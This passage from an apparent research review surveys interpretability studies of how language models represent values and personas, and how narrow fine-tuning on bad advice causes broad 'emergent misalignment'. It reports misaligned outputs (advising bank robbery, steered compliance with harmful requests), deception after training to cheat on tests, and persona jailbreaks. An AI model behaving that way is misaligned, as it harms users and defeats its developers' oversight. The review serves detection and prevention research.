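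Reblitz-Richardson also studied conflicts between concerns, using 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of 15 pairs. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. He trained a probe for each pair and calculated how much of its direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for the two concerns. At the best layer, the average was 12%, compared with 4% for planes spanned by two unrelated concerns and an expected 0.1% for a random plane. The two concerns contributed about equally.

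He concludes that the model represents the tension itself and has not already resolved it. If so, a conflict between kindness and thrift might have its own representation, which a model could later build into a general value. But the dilemmas are brief stories, while the sentences about single concerns are plain statements, and he attributes the separate cluster of dilemma directions to this difference in style. The 12% is also not clearly low, since a cosine of 0.21, the best agreement he found between two measurements of the same concern, corresponds to about 4% of squared length. The dilemma directions could therefore consist of the two concerns, a change of style and a lot of noise.

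These probes detect that a text is about care or authority. It is unclear whether what they detect affects the models' behaviour, because Reblitz-Richardson's interventions were preliminary and had no random-direction control. It helps to start from a model's choices when studying values that affect behaviour.

### A preference vector across personas

Gilg and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, and partly with the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. The tasks they offered in pairs included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with something harmful. From the choices they fitted a utility μ for each task, using a Thurstonian model:

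P(the model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A's utility exceeds B's by 1, the model picks A about 84% of the time. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, utilities from three independent repetitions had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals, so the choices were far from random.

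The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of a prompt that contained only that task. On new tasks, its predictions correlated at about 0.83 with the fitted utilities. The main worry is that the probe only detects what kind of task it is given. If Gemma prefers mathematics, for example, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its preferences fairly well. In the earlier report, a probe tested on topics absent from its training still reached 0.82, while a probe on a small text-embedding model reached only 0.35.

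A better way to separate evaluation from description is to keep the task fixed and change what the model likes. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma ten-sentence biographies to adopt and changed one sentence, for example from being fascinated by talks about AI to finding them painfully dull. Out of 50 tasks, the relevant one had the probe score that responded most in 36 of 40 comparisons.

They also prompted the model to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and compared the probe's scores for harmful requests and for benign rewrites of them. The harmful versions scored lower in the default Assistant persona but higher under the evil persona, with the gap moving from −4.52 to +1.15. The gap reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activation at the end of the assistant's turn. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, it only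 narrowed. Prompting Gemma to be a compulsive liar similarly reversed the scores of true and false claims. The flips on "opposite day" counted against Lampinen and colleagues' probes, but a probe of preferences should flip when the persona changes, because the preferences really have changed.

The test of sharing used seven personas: the Assistant, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The researchers fitted utilities and trained a probe for each. The excess transfer seen from the Assistant to the evil persona occurred in all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona. In each pairing, the probe did better than the correlation between the two sets of utilities, and the average correlation was 0.44.

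The personas share something, but the evil persona is weak evidence for it. The correlation of 0.24 means that the Assistant's probe accounts for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities, compared with about two thirds of the variance in the Assistant's own. The result also seems fragile. In the earlier report, the default persona's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with the utilities of a sadist persona, also called Damien Kross. The two analyses used different tasks and read activations at different tokens and neighbouring layers, but these differences should not matter much if the shared representation is robust. A probe trained on a milder villain did predict the sadist's utilities, with a correlation of 0.68. The activations therefore evidently contained information about what the sadist wanted that a probe trained only on the Assistant did not capture.

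Part of the reason is that each probe is biased towards the persona it was trained on. Across the 30 pairings that did not involve the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues found that a probe's predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona whose activations it was applied to, and at 0.67 with those of its training persona. For example, when the mathematician's probe is applied to the slacker's activations, its scores tend to look more like the mathematician's preferences than the slacker's. The predictions leaned towards the Assistant no more than towards several other personas. This counts against the possibility, which the researchers considered, that the probes were detecting an Assistant underneath every persona.

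With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation for a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. One would expect this if each persona's utilities depended on a common component and a specific one, since mixing personas makes the specific components cancel. However, the cosine similarity between probes averaged only 0.09 across personas, well below the 0.26 for the six moral concerns. By that measure, two moral concerns such as care and fairness are more alike than the preferences of two personas such as a mathematician and a strategist. The researchers respond that probes with very different weights can still read equivalent information, and they treat the successful predictions as the real evidence of sharing.

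Steering produced the largest effects. The researchers added the Assistant's preference vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, a vector about 6% as long as a typical activation made every persona choose the favoured task nearly every time. It could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks over harmful ones. The earlier report, which used a probe from layer 31, found a shift of only about 17 percentage points. The later study found that the effect peaks at layer 23 and is strong only between layers 17 and 26, which may explain much of the difference.

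In open-ended conversation, the vector's effect depended on the persona. It raised a judge's rating of the evil persona's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The vector is therefore not simply a direction for evil. But at a slightly higher strength, it also raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

Gilg and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the vector just makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If it did, it would push the evil persona towards the harmful task whichever task they steered, but the persona's choice followed the steering. They had also trained the probe without any persona prompt. They concede that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how prominent a task is in context. Prominence seems to me the more serious rival explanation,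 because adding a vector to a task's tokens might draw the model's attention to the task without making the model value it more.

Deleting the preference vector left 98% to 99% of Gemma's pairwise choices unchanged, while deleting a random direction left only 75% to 96% unchanged. The researchers think each choice depends on many directions at once. They add that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activation to matter, though that fits poorly with the larger effect of deleting a random direction. A researcher can use the preference vector to read and steer several personas' preferences, but their choices barely depend on it. It therefore falls short as evidence of merging, which concerns what behaviour depends on.

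The evidence from Qwen is also less favourable. The probe was at least as accurate as in Gemma, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks the steering effect was about a fifteenth as large, and transfer was close to zero for a sadist persona that came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress its personas' preferences into a shared subspace, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. If so, sharing in a small model may reflect its limited capacity more than how its values relate.

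An earlier version of the abstract described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". The October 2026 version says that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas tested. The weaker wording fits the results better, given the bias towards the training persona and the failures in Qwen.

### Traits that vary with the persona

Traits seem to carry over less well. A trait vector is a steering vector for a characteristic such as assertiveness. Researchers usually make one by prompting a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) did for 240 traits. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeated this process while the model was playing other personas. The resulting vectors differed materially from the Assistant's,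 and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. These differences also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and in how well probes worked.

Evaluation could be shared even if traits are not, because the two do different jobs. A preference is a single quantity, and whatever part of the network makes the choice can use it in the same form whoever is choosing. A trait is a way of behaving. An assertive mathematician insists on a proof, while an assertive strategist delivers an ultimatum. Suppose that persona p's activation for a task x is

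h = U_p(x)·e + r_p(x),

where U_p(x) is how much the persona wants the task, e is a direction common to all personas, and r_p(x) is everything else. A probe for utility can recover e under any persona. A trait vector is a difference between whole activations, so it also picks up whatever is peculiar to the persona in r_p.

The existing studies do not establish this division, because they used different methods. Regression keeps only what helps predict utility, while subtraction keeps everything that differs on average. The preference probes would also have looked persona-dependent if Gilg and colleagues had compared only their directions, which had an average cosine of 0.09 between personas. The better argument for a real difference is that a single preference vector steered every persona's choices in Gemma, whereas the effects of trait vectors varied. A fair comparison would extract both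 kinds of vector from one model, using the same method and personas.

Weak evidence suggests that evaluation and persona might also differ in depth. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* reports that personas differed strongly only in the final third of the layers, across several pretrained models. Steering changed Gemma's preferences in much earlier layers, between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through. A network could evaluate options with shared machinery and add most of the persona's manner later. But the persona must already have some influence by the time the network evaluates options, because the evil character's preferences differ from the Assistant's.

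Even within one persona, traits with separate directions may not have separate effects. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) steered two language models along directions for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. Steering one trait changed others, even after the researchers made the directions exactly perpendicular. If kindness and thrift behaved like this, steering the company's model towards kindness could change how it bargains, even if the two directions were perpendicular.

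### A general axis alongside separate values

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the boldest claim for a general representation. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and applied PCA to its activations. At layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated with the model's answer at 0.892. No other component's correlation exceeded 0.3.

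Steering along the same axis changed whether the model called a news headline positive or negative. It also changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The researchers then derived a truth axis from the model's activations as it judged simple statements about alphabetical order. Scores along the two axes had a correlation of 0.995. The researchers concluded that the model represents "good" and "true" on a common dimension, which they named the valence-assent axis.

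Steering along the axis also changed the model's reasoning. When the researchers steered the model towards a false answer and asked it to think first, its reasoning often contained a made-up argument for that answer. One such argument was that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h".

It is less clear that the axis represents value. In most of these tasks the model was about to approve or reject something, so the largest difference between its activations may simply have been between a favourable and an unfavourable answer. The word "assent" in the axis's name is consistent with this reading. Lampinen and colleagues suspected something similar about their own probes. The model could represent the verdict in the same way across tasks and still reach it for entirely separate reasons.

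Two further results are harder to explain with a single axis. *Negative Before Positive* found that several open models process bad news in early layers and good news mainly in middle to late ones. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya compared moral goodness with grammatical correctness and found that in some models, a sentence's moral content influenced the representation of its grammar more than it influences human judgments of grammar. Ablating the direction for morality corrected this. If morality and grammar had shared one direction, the ablation should have destroyed the grammatical judgment too, so they were probably separate representations that interfered with each other.

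Other probes distinguish values clearly. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The training texts discussed each value in the abstract, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each word brought the value to mind. The researchers then applied the probes to stories about concrete events and to reasoning about decisions. Texts about a value generally scored highest on that value's probe, even when a story never named the value.

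Steering along a value's direction changed which events the models judged relevant to the value and which actions they chose. It did not change their judgments of the abstract texts, and the researchers propose that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the abstract texts were already so clearly relevant or irrelevant that steering had little room to change the judgments. They had removed such clear-cut cases from the concrete tests. The probes measure whether a text brings equality to mind, not whether the model favours equality, so finding distinct probes for different subjects is weaker evidence of distinct values than the steering results.

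A general axis and separate values can easily coexist, and the geometry of the earlier worked example shows how. Suppose again that each value's direction is wᵢ = √c·u + √(1−c)·vᵢ, where u is common to all of them. Suppose also that, over some set of texts, the activations have variance σ² along u and variance 1 along each vᵢ, and that these variations are independent. The correlation between the scores for two values is then

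cσ² / (cσ² + 1 − c).

With c = 0.26, as for the moral concerns, the correlation is 0.26 when σ² = 1 and 0.97 when σ² = 100. The angle between the two directions is the same in both cases, so a researcher who compared directions would call the values largely separate, while one who correlated scores on texts that differ mainly in how good or bad they are would call them nearly identical. Lu and colleagues' figure of 0.995 is a correlation between scores, and they note that their axis differs from the vectors for individual tasks.

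The choice of method has the same effect. PCA will pick out the common axis u first when σ² is large. Probes trained to distinguish equality from courage will rely on the vᵢ, because u doesn't help them separate the two. The separate values may also contribute to the common axis, as they would in a settlement.

This can make a comparison before and after fine-tuning misleading. Suppose refund training makes the company's model react more strongly along u, raising σ² from 10 to 100, and changes nothing else. The correlation between the model's kindness and thrift scores would rise from 0.78 to 0.97. A researcher who measured only that correlation would wrongly conclude that the model's representations of the two values had merged.

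## Features compared before and after narrow fine-tuning

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after training, and emergent misalignment has been its main test case. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-4o with copies fine-tuned on bad advice.

GPT-4o generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any one domain made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

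### From two million features to ten

The researchers first trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining documents. They chose the base model because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pretraining. The SAE has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on a typical token.

They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts, which tend to bring out misaligned answers. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature i, they averaged the activation over all tokens except the system message and computed

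Δᵢ = (average activation of i after fine-tuning) − (average activation of i before fine-tuning).

They ranked the features by Δᵢ, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

To see which of the 1,000 features affect behaviour, the researchers added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they looked for the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They ended up with ten features that caused misalignment in the original model when added and reduced it in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

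Finally, they interpreted the ten features by examining the texts that most activated each one. The feature with the strongest effect, tenth in the ranking, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German fighter pilot laughing about firing on a crowded market square. In chat data it responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character. When a persona jailbreak was paired with another kind of jailbreak, the feature was more active on the persona jailbreak in about 93% of pairs. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature because it seems to represent a kind of character rather than harmful content in general.

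### What the toxic persona feature predicts and controls

The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the synthetic advice and code datasets. However, copies of GPT-4o trained on human-written answers gave some misaligned responses without much activation of the feature. Those copies were also incoherent, and the researchers think a different process was responsible.

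The feature was also more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the misalignment score rose above zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Similarly, GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests scored zero on the main evaluation, but it was more deceptive on other evaluations and its toxic persona feature was more active. These results suggest that at least part of the explanation is one general change rather than a collection of narrower ones.

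According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the feature's direction nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The legal model's misbehaviour presumably also depended on other features.

Wang and colleagues also investigated why fine-tuning would activate this feature. They steered the original model towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong answers and got worse on almost every set of correct ones. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the model's error on bad car advice through recruitment, making an existing feature more active without needing a new connection between cars and crime. That feature also affects conversations about money.

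Reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on written answers shows a model in detail how a careless or malicious adviser talks, but o3-mini received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. It still became broadly misaligned, especially in a version that OpenAI had trained without safety data. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the training uses a representation that already exists. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes named a persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". The SAE was for GPT-4o, however, so the evidence about o3-mini comes only from its behavior and written reasoning.

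The misalignment was easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to roughly zero, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This would be surprising if the original fine-tuning had reorganized the model's values. But after retraining on health advice, the model's toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original GPT-4o, and it still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. So some of what the model had learned about code stayed bound to code, while good examples from an unrelated domain reduced its broad misbehaviour.

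### Several features with different roles

The toxic persona is only one of the ten features, and several of the others represent sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction. The ten features' directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, but they have different effects. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering it towards a satire feature made it give more wrong answers.

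Each training set also activated a different mixture of features. Training on obviously wrong advice raised the sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. No fine-tuned model's misbehavior exactly matched the pattern produced by any single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open-weight models across thirteen training sets, shows that models with the same overall misalignment rate can differ in what they do wrong, so equal rates don't establish that two models have changed in the same way.

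In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour studied the features at the other end of the ranking, which became less active after training on bad advice. Many of these represent answering questions or giving advice. The feature whose activity fell most responds to instructional web pages and, in conversations, to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. He calls it the assistant persona feature. Of the features he restored by steering, only this one brought misalignment below 1% across all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1%.

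Many of the features that best restored alignment did little to cause misalignment when Dupré la Tour subtracted them from the original GPT-4o. When GPT-5 was asked to compare answers, it described the ones steered away from the assistant persona as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". The toxic persona feature, by contrast, could be used both to cause misalignment and to restore alignment. He therefore describes the misaligned persona features as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

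A single axis from good to evil would not produce this asymmetry, because subtracting whatever restored alignment should destroy it. The asymmetry also bears on whether the original model's good values had merged. If its honesty, caution and concern for users all depended on the assistant persona feature, subtracting that feature should have damaged all of them. They apparently had other support, possibly from the remaining assistant features, which the experiment left in place.

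### Replications and the source of persona features

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, found similar features in two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared activations just before the model starts its answer and looked for the SAE features whose directions were closest to the average change. After training on bad medical advice, the features that rose included an "evil persona" in Llama and a fictional villain in Qwen. Removing ten such features from a single layer substantially reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it. The features were also fairly stable when they repeated the Llama fine-tuning with three random seeds. Of the top 200 features, 145 appeared every time, including all ten they had picked out.

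The researchers were surprised that many of the misalignment features also became more active after training on *good* medical advice, though to a lesser extent. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model suppresses these features so strongly that any fine-tuning weakens that suppression slightly.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled for domain by fine-tuning models on good and bad answers from the same domain and subtracting one model's activations from the other's. They tested medical, legal and security advice in four open-weight models. In all four, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active after training on bad advice than after training on good advice, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active.

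About a fifth of the 126 features chosen for steering caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features that had risen by similar amounts almost never caused misalignment.

However, the size of the increase in a feature's activation did not predict how well the feature steered the model. Features that were good at causing misalignment did not always suppress it, and the best ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across all the training domains. Activation changes can identify candidate features, but they give little indication of how much behaviour depends on each one.

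To investigate where the persona features come from, Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or coercive control, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. The sarcasm features responded to a tone found in texts on very different subjects. The developers have not published the models' training data, so the search used a public corpus instead, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

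Fine-tuning a model on the thousand documents that most activated a feature increased that feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. But training on the documents for three features did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to matching questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the misalignment rate after training on them reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with under 10% of answers incoherent. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents.

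Vetter and colleagues suggest as one interpretation that fine-tuning binds a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant's role. In the terms used earlier, this would be a change in gating. The model could already represent villains when it read about them, and training would have made that representation active when the model answered as the assistant. The human-written text may also have failed simply because it made the models incoherent.

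### Persona vectors

A second method starts with a named trait, so it needs no SAE. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of a paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, describes an automated pipeline that takes a trait such as "evil" and a short description of it. The pipeline writes its own contrasting prompts and uses them to make a trait vector v, which Anthropic calls a persona vector. To measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along the trait, one can compute

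shift = (average activation after − average activation before)·v / ‖v‖.

The researchers did this mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Training on mathematics answers with mistakes increased all three. This doesn't show that the three share a direction, because a single change in the model's character could increase several separate traits.

They could also predict which traits a dataset would encourage by measuring how strongly it activated each vector. More surprisingly, they could prevent a trait from developing by steering the model *towards* it during training. The added vector already supplied the shift that reduced the loss on the bad data, so there was less pressure for gradient descent to produce that shift in the weights. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the trait but made the model less capable.

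Persona vectors can only measure traits that someone has thought to name. If fine-tuning created a new value that lay partly along the evil vector, this method would record it as an increase in evil. The vectors also come from the model's default assistant persona, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* suggests that such probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from that persona, as it does in emergent misalignment.

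Researchers can use the method to find when the representations form. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits from successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had the model continue a story about what Alex, a character who intends to cause harm, would do with a lost wallet. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour took much longer than evil to become steerable. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant.

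A direction extracted from stories about someone else, long before the model became an assistant, can change how the assistant behaves. This is good evidence that recruitment is possible. Nadaf's persona subspace, which he extracted before any harmful fine-tuning, also supports this.

The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pretraining. A direction can evidently keep much of its effect even after the model's own direction for the trait has moved far from it. Two value directions could likewise move closer together or further apart with little change in what either does.

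### What a dictionary from the original model can miss

Wang and colleagues' design is biased towards finding that fine-tuning recruits existing features. An SAE trained on the base model contains only that model's features, so every change after fine-tuning has to appear as a rise or fall in one of them. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method.

Suppose the refund training gives the company's model a new direction g for concern about everyone's welfare, and the old dictionary has no feature that points along g. The SAE still reconstructs each activation from old features. If an old kindness feature has a cosine of 0.3 with g, a new activation of size c along g adds 0.3c to the activation's component along the kindness direction, so the kindness feature may activate more strongly. Old features for thrift or fairness may rise too, and whatever the dictionary cannot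 express goes into the reconstruction error, which is left out of the ranking. A researcher would conclude that training had made use of several old features when it had created a new direction.

The ten misalignment features that Arditi and Chen highlight in Llama have cosines of 0.08 to 0.13 with the average change in activations, well above the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The squares of the ten cosines add up to 0.11, so the features account for about 11% of the change's squared length if their directions are perpendicular, and probably less if they overlap. Much of the other 89% may concern medicine or the style of the training answers, but it could also contain a new value representation, which a ranking of old features would not reveal.

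An SAE's training data also affects which features it captures. In a preliminary comparison, Arditi and Chen found substantially fewer features relevant to misalignment with an SAE trained only on pretraining text, as OpenAI's was, than with SAEs whose training included chat data. A feature that seems new may therefore be an old one that the SAE did not capture.

Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay much the same during a brief fine-tuning, and suggest that longer training may require crosscoders. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once. As *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains, it gives each feature a pair of directions, one per model, and can therefore potentially identify features that only the fine-tuned model has. If a feature's directions in the two models are d and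 d′, the usual measure is

R = ‖d‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖),

where d belongs to the original model. R is about ½ for a feature that both models use, and near 0 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss small changes. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and a feature that matters in a few narrow situations does little to improve overall reconstruction, so the crosscoder uses its capacity for what the models have in common. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model.

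In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and trained them to predict the difference in activations. In models with emergent misalignment, they too found a toxic persona feature, along with one for apologizing and refusing. The words that most activated the toxic feature concerned seduction, role-play and manipulation, but also cryptocurrency and risky investments. Risky financial advice is a common training set for emergent misalignment, so the feature may combine the effects of that narrow training with the general persona. Alternatively, a dictionary of under 20,000 features might have too few to represent the two separately.

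This design has the opposite bias, since it reserves some features for differences between the models and uses them to explain whatever changed. A reserved feature is not necessarily new, so Kassem and colleagues also steer the original model with each one. If steering already works there, the feature probably reflects an ability the model had before fine-tuning. If steering changes behaviour only after fine-tuning, the case for a new representation is stronger, though training might instead have opened a later gate that kept an existing representation from affecting behaviour.

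### Persona-model collapse

The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning changes which persona the model adopts. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also damages the mechanisms that represent personas and keep them apart. They compared four models with copies trained on either insecure or secure code by having them all answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters.

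After fine-tuning on insecure code, the characters' answers became more extreme and less consistent. GPT-4o originally answered 0 or 5 on the 0–5 scale 19% of the time, which rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. After insecure code, the same character's repeated answers to one question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code and none before fine-tuning. None of the models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

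The researchers then gave the three versions of Qwen3-235B short descriptions of 1,000 characters and measured the participation ratio of the activations. At the final layer, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Moving every character the same distance towards evil cannot explain this result, because it would leave the ratio unchanged. Costa and Vicente suggest that the toxic persona feature might as easily reflect a failure to keep personas coherent as the choice of a dark one.

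A second observation counts against the idea that the models simply adopted a villain's persona. When the models answered as themselves, most of the insecure versions gave high ratings to nearly every moral concern, including care and fairness. This seems more like confusion than malice, since original models playing toxic characters rated care and fairness low.

If this is right, collapse could be mistaken for merging, since both would lower the participation ratio. But merging would produce a general value that gives the model a consistent way to decide new cases, while collapse would make its decisions less consistent.

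The internal evidence for collapse is thin. It comes from one model and one training run per condition, and the extra fall in the participation ratio averaged only half a percentage point across all 94 layers. Amplifying one axis could also lower the ratio without erasing any distinction between characters. If 20 axes matter equally and fine-tuning multiplies the variance along one of them by 2.7, the ratio falls from 20 to 17.9, about the size of the drop in Qwen3. Much of the inconsistency also appeared after harmless training on secure code. The study's measure of answer stability fell by an average of 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. Qwen3's coherence score on open questions fell from 99 to 46 after secure code and to 51 after insecure code.

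The steering and retraining results are also easier to explain if the model's persona mechanisms survive fine-tuning. Adding one direction to the original GPT-4o's activations makes it misaligned without changing any weights, and retraining on about 120 good examples undoes the effect of 6,000 bad ones. Still, fine-tuning could both misalign the model and collapse the distinctions between its characters. To separate the two effects, Costa and Vicente propose training a model on harmful data while penalizing any change in its in-character questionnaire answers, then testing it on new characters and questions. If the model still became broadly misaligned while keeping those characters distinct, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

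## Blocking and transplanting the shared representation

Most of the studies in the previous section looked for features that had changed in models after fine-tuning. Interfering with the training is a stronger test. If researchers stop a model from using a particular representation during fine-tuning and it becomes broadly misaligned anyway, the misalignment did not depend on that representation. Researchers can also move a component's output from one fine-tuned model to another. If it has the same effect there, the two fine-tunes probably work in similar ways, even if their training data covered different subjects.

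### One answer, two imagined writers

Before any harmful training, Nadaf chose which representation he would block. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer a question under a neutral prompt, then read that answer twice under different system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). One described the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance, and the other described a cautious writer. The answer was identical both times, so the difference between the model's activations on its words reflects what the prompts implied about the writer.

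He repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. This gave 288 difference vectors per domain across 24 layers, and he kept the four perpendicular directions that best captured them. By the overlap formula given earlier, the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. Even the least similar pair, medicine and code, had an overlap of 0.479.

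These figures look less impressive beside the result for writing style. Subspaces built in the same way from style contrasts, such as formal versus casual writing, overlapped by 0.801. Nadaf argues that style contrasts will score highly on any comparison across domains because formal prose looks much the same in medicine as in code. But the persona subspace may still represent style, for instance if the model expects reckless people to write casually.

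To test this, he checked whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. He combined the four persona subspaces into one eight-dimensional core, did the same for style, and measured the overlap between the two cores. The overlap was 0.182, below the limit of 0.30 he had set in advance, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The overlap with a core built from changes of topic was 0.097. The persona and style cores are still related, since random cores of this size would overlap by only 8/5,120, or about 0.0016.

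All of the persona prompts contrast recklessness with care. The overlap of 0.513 is therefore evidence that the model represents this one contrast similarly in four subjects, but not that different values share a representation, as kindness and thrift would have to in the company's model.

### Removing and injecting the subspace

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace at three of its 48 layers. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace at a layer, each activation h becomes

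h − QQᵀh,

which is the earlier ablation formula extended to several directions. He did this on every training pass and switched it off before testing, so the tests show what the weights had learned without the subspace. For the opposite intervention, he took the original model and added the subspace's leading direction to its activations while it answered.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
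|---|---|---|
| Removal throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Removal only while a fine-tuned model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% without removal; 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
| Injection into the original model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random vector of the same length |
| Removal from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

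The 45.4% comes from the strongest injection he had decided in advance to count, which was 30% as long as a typical activation. At that strength, 98% of answers were still coherent, compared with fewer than 5% at the next strength he tried.

The random subspace is a weaker control than it looks, because four random directions out of 5,120 contain very little of a typical activation, whereas the model makes substantial use of the persona subspace. Removing any other heavily used subspace might also have disrupted the training, but Nadaf did not test one. The fine-tuned model does not seem obviously damaged, however, since it scored 96 for coherence, compared with 86 for the model trained normally. The persona subspace also resembles the direction for the model's default assistant persona, with an average cosine similarity of 0.565, but the model still gave no misaligned answers when the removal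 excluded that direction.

The injection result is the best evidence that fine-tuning recruits an existing representation. Pushing the original model's activations along one direction per layer was enough to produce misaligned answers to a wide range of questions, so those behaviours must have had a common influence before any training on bad advice. Fine-tuning evidently used that influence, because broad misalignment did not develop when the subspace was unavailable.

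Some merging could still have happened on top of this, since Nadaf did not run the same intervention before and after the fine-tuning. As the second row of the table shows, removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf could not tell whether the finished model had acquired other ways to misbehave or whether removal is a weaker intervention at that stage.

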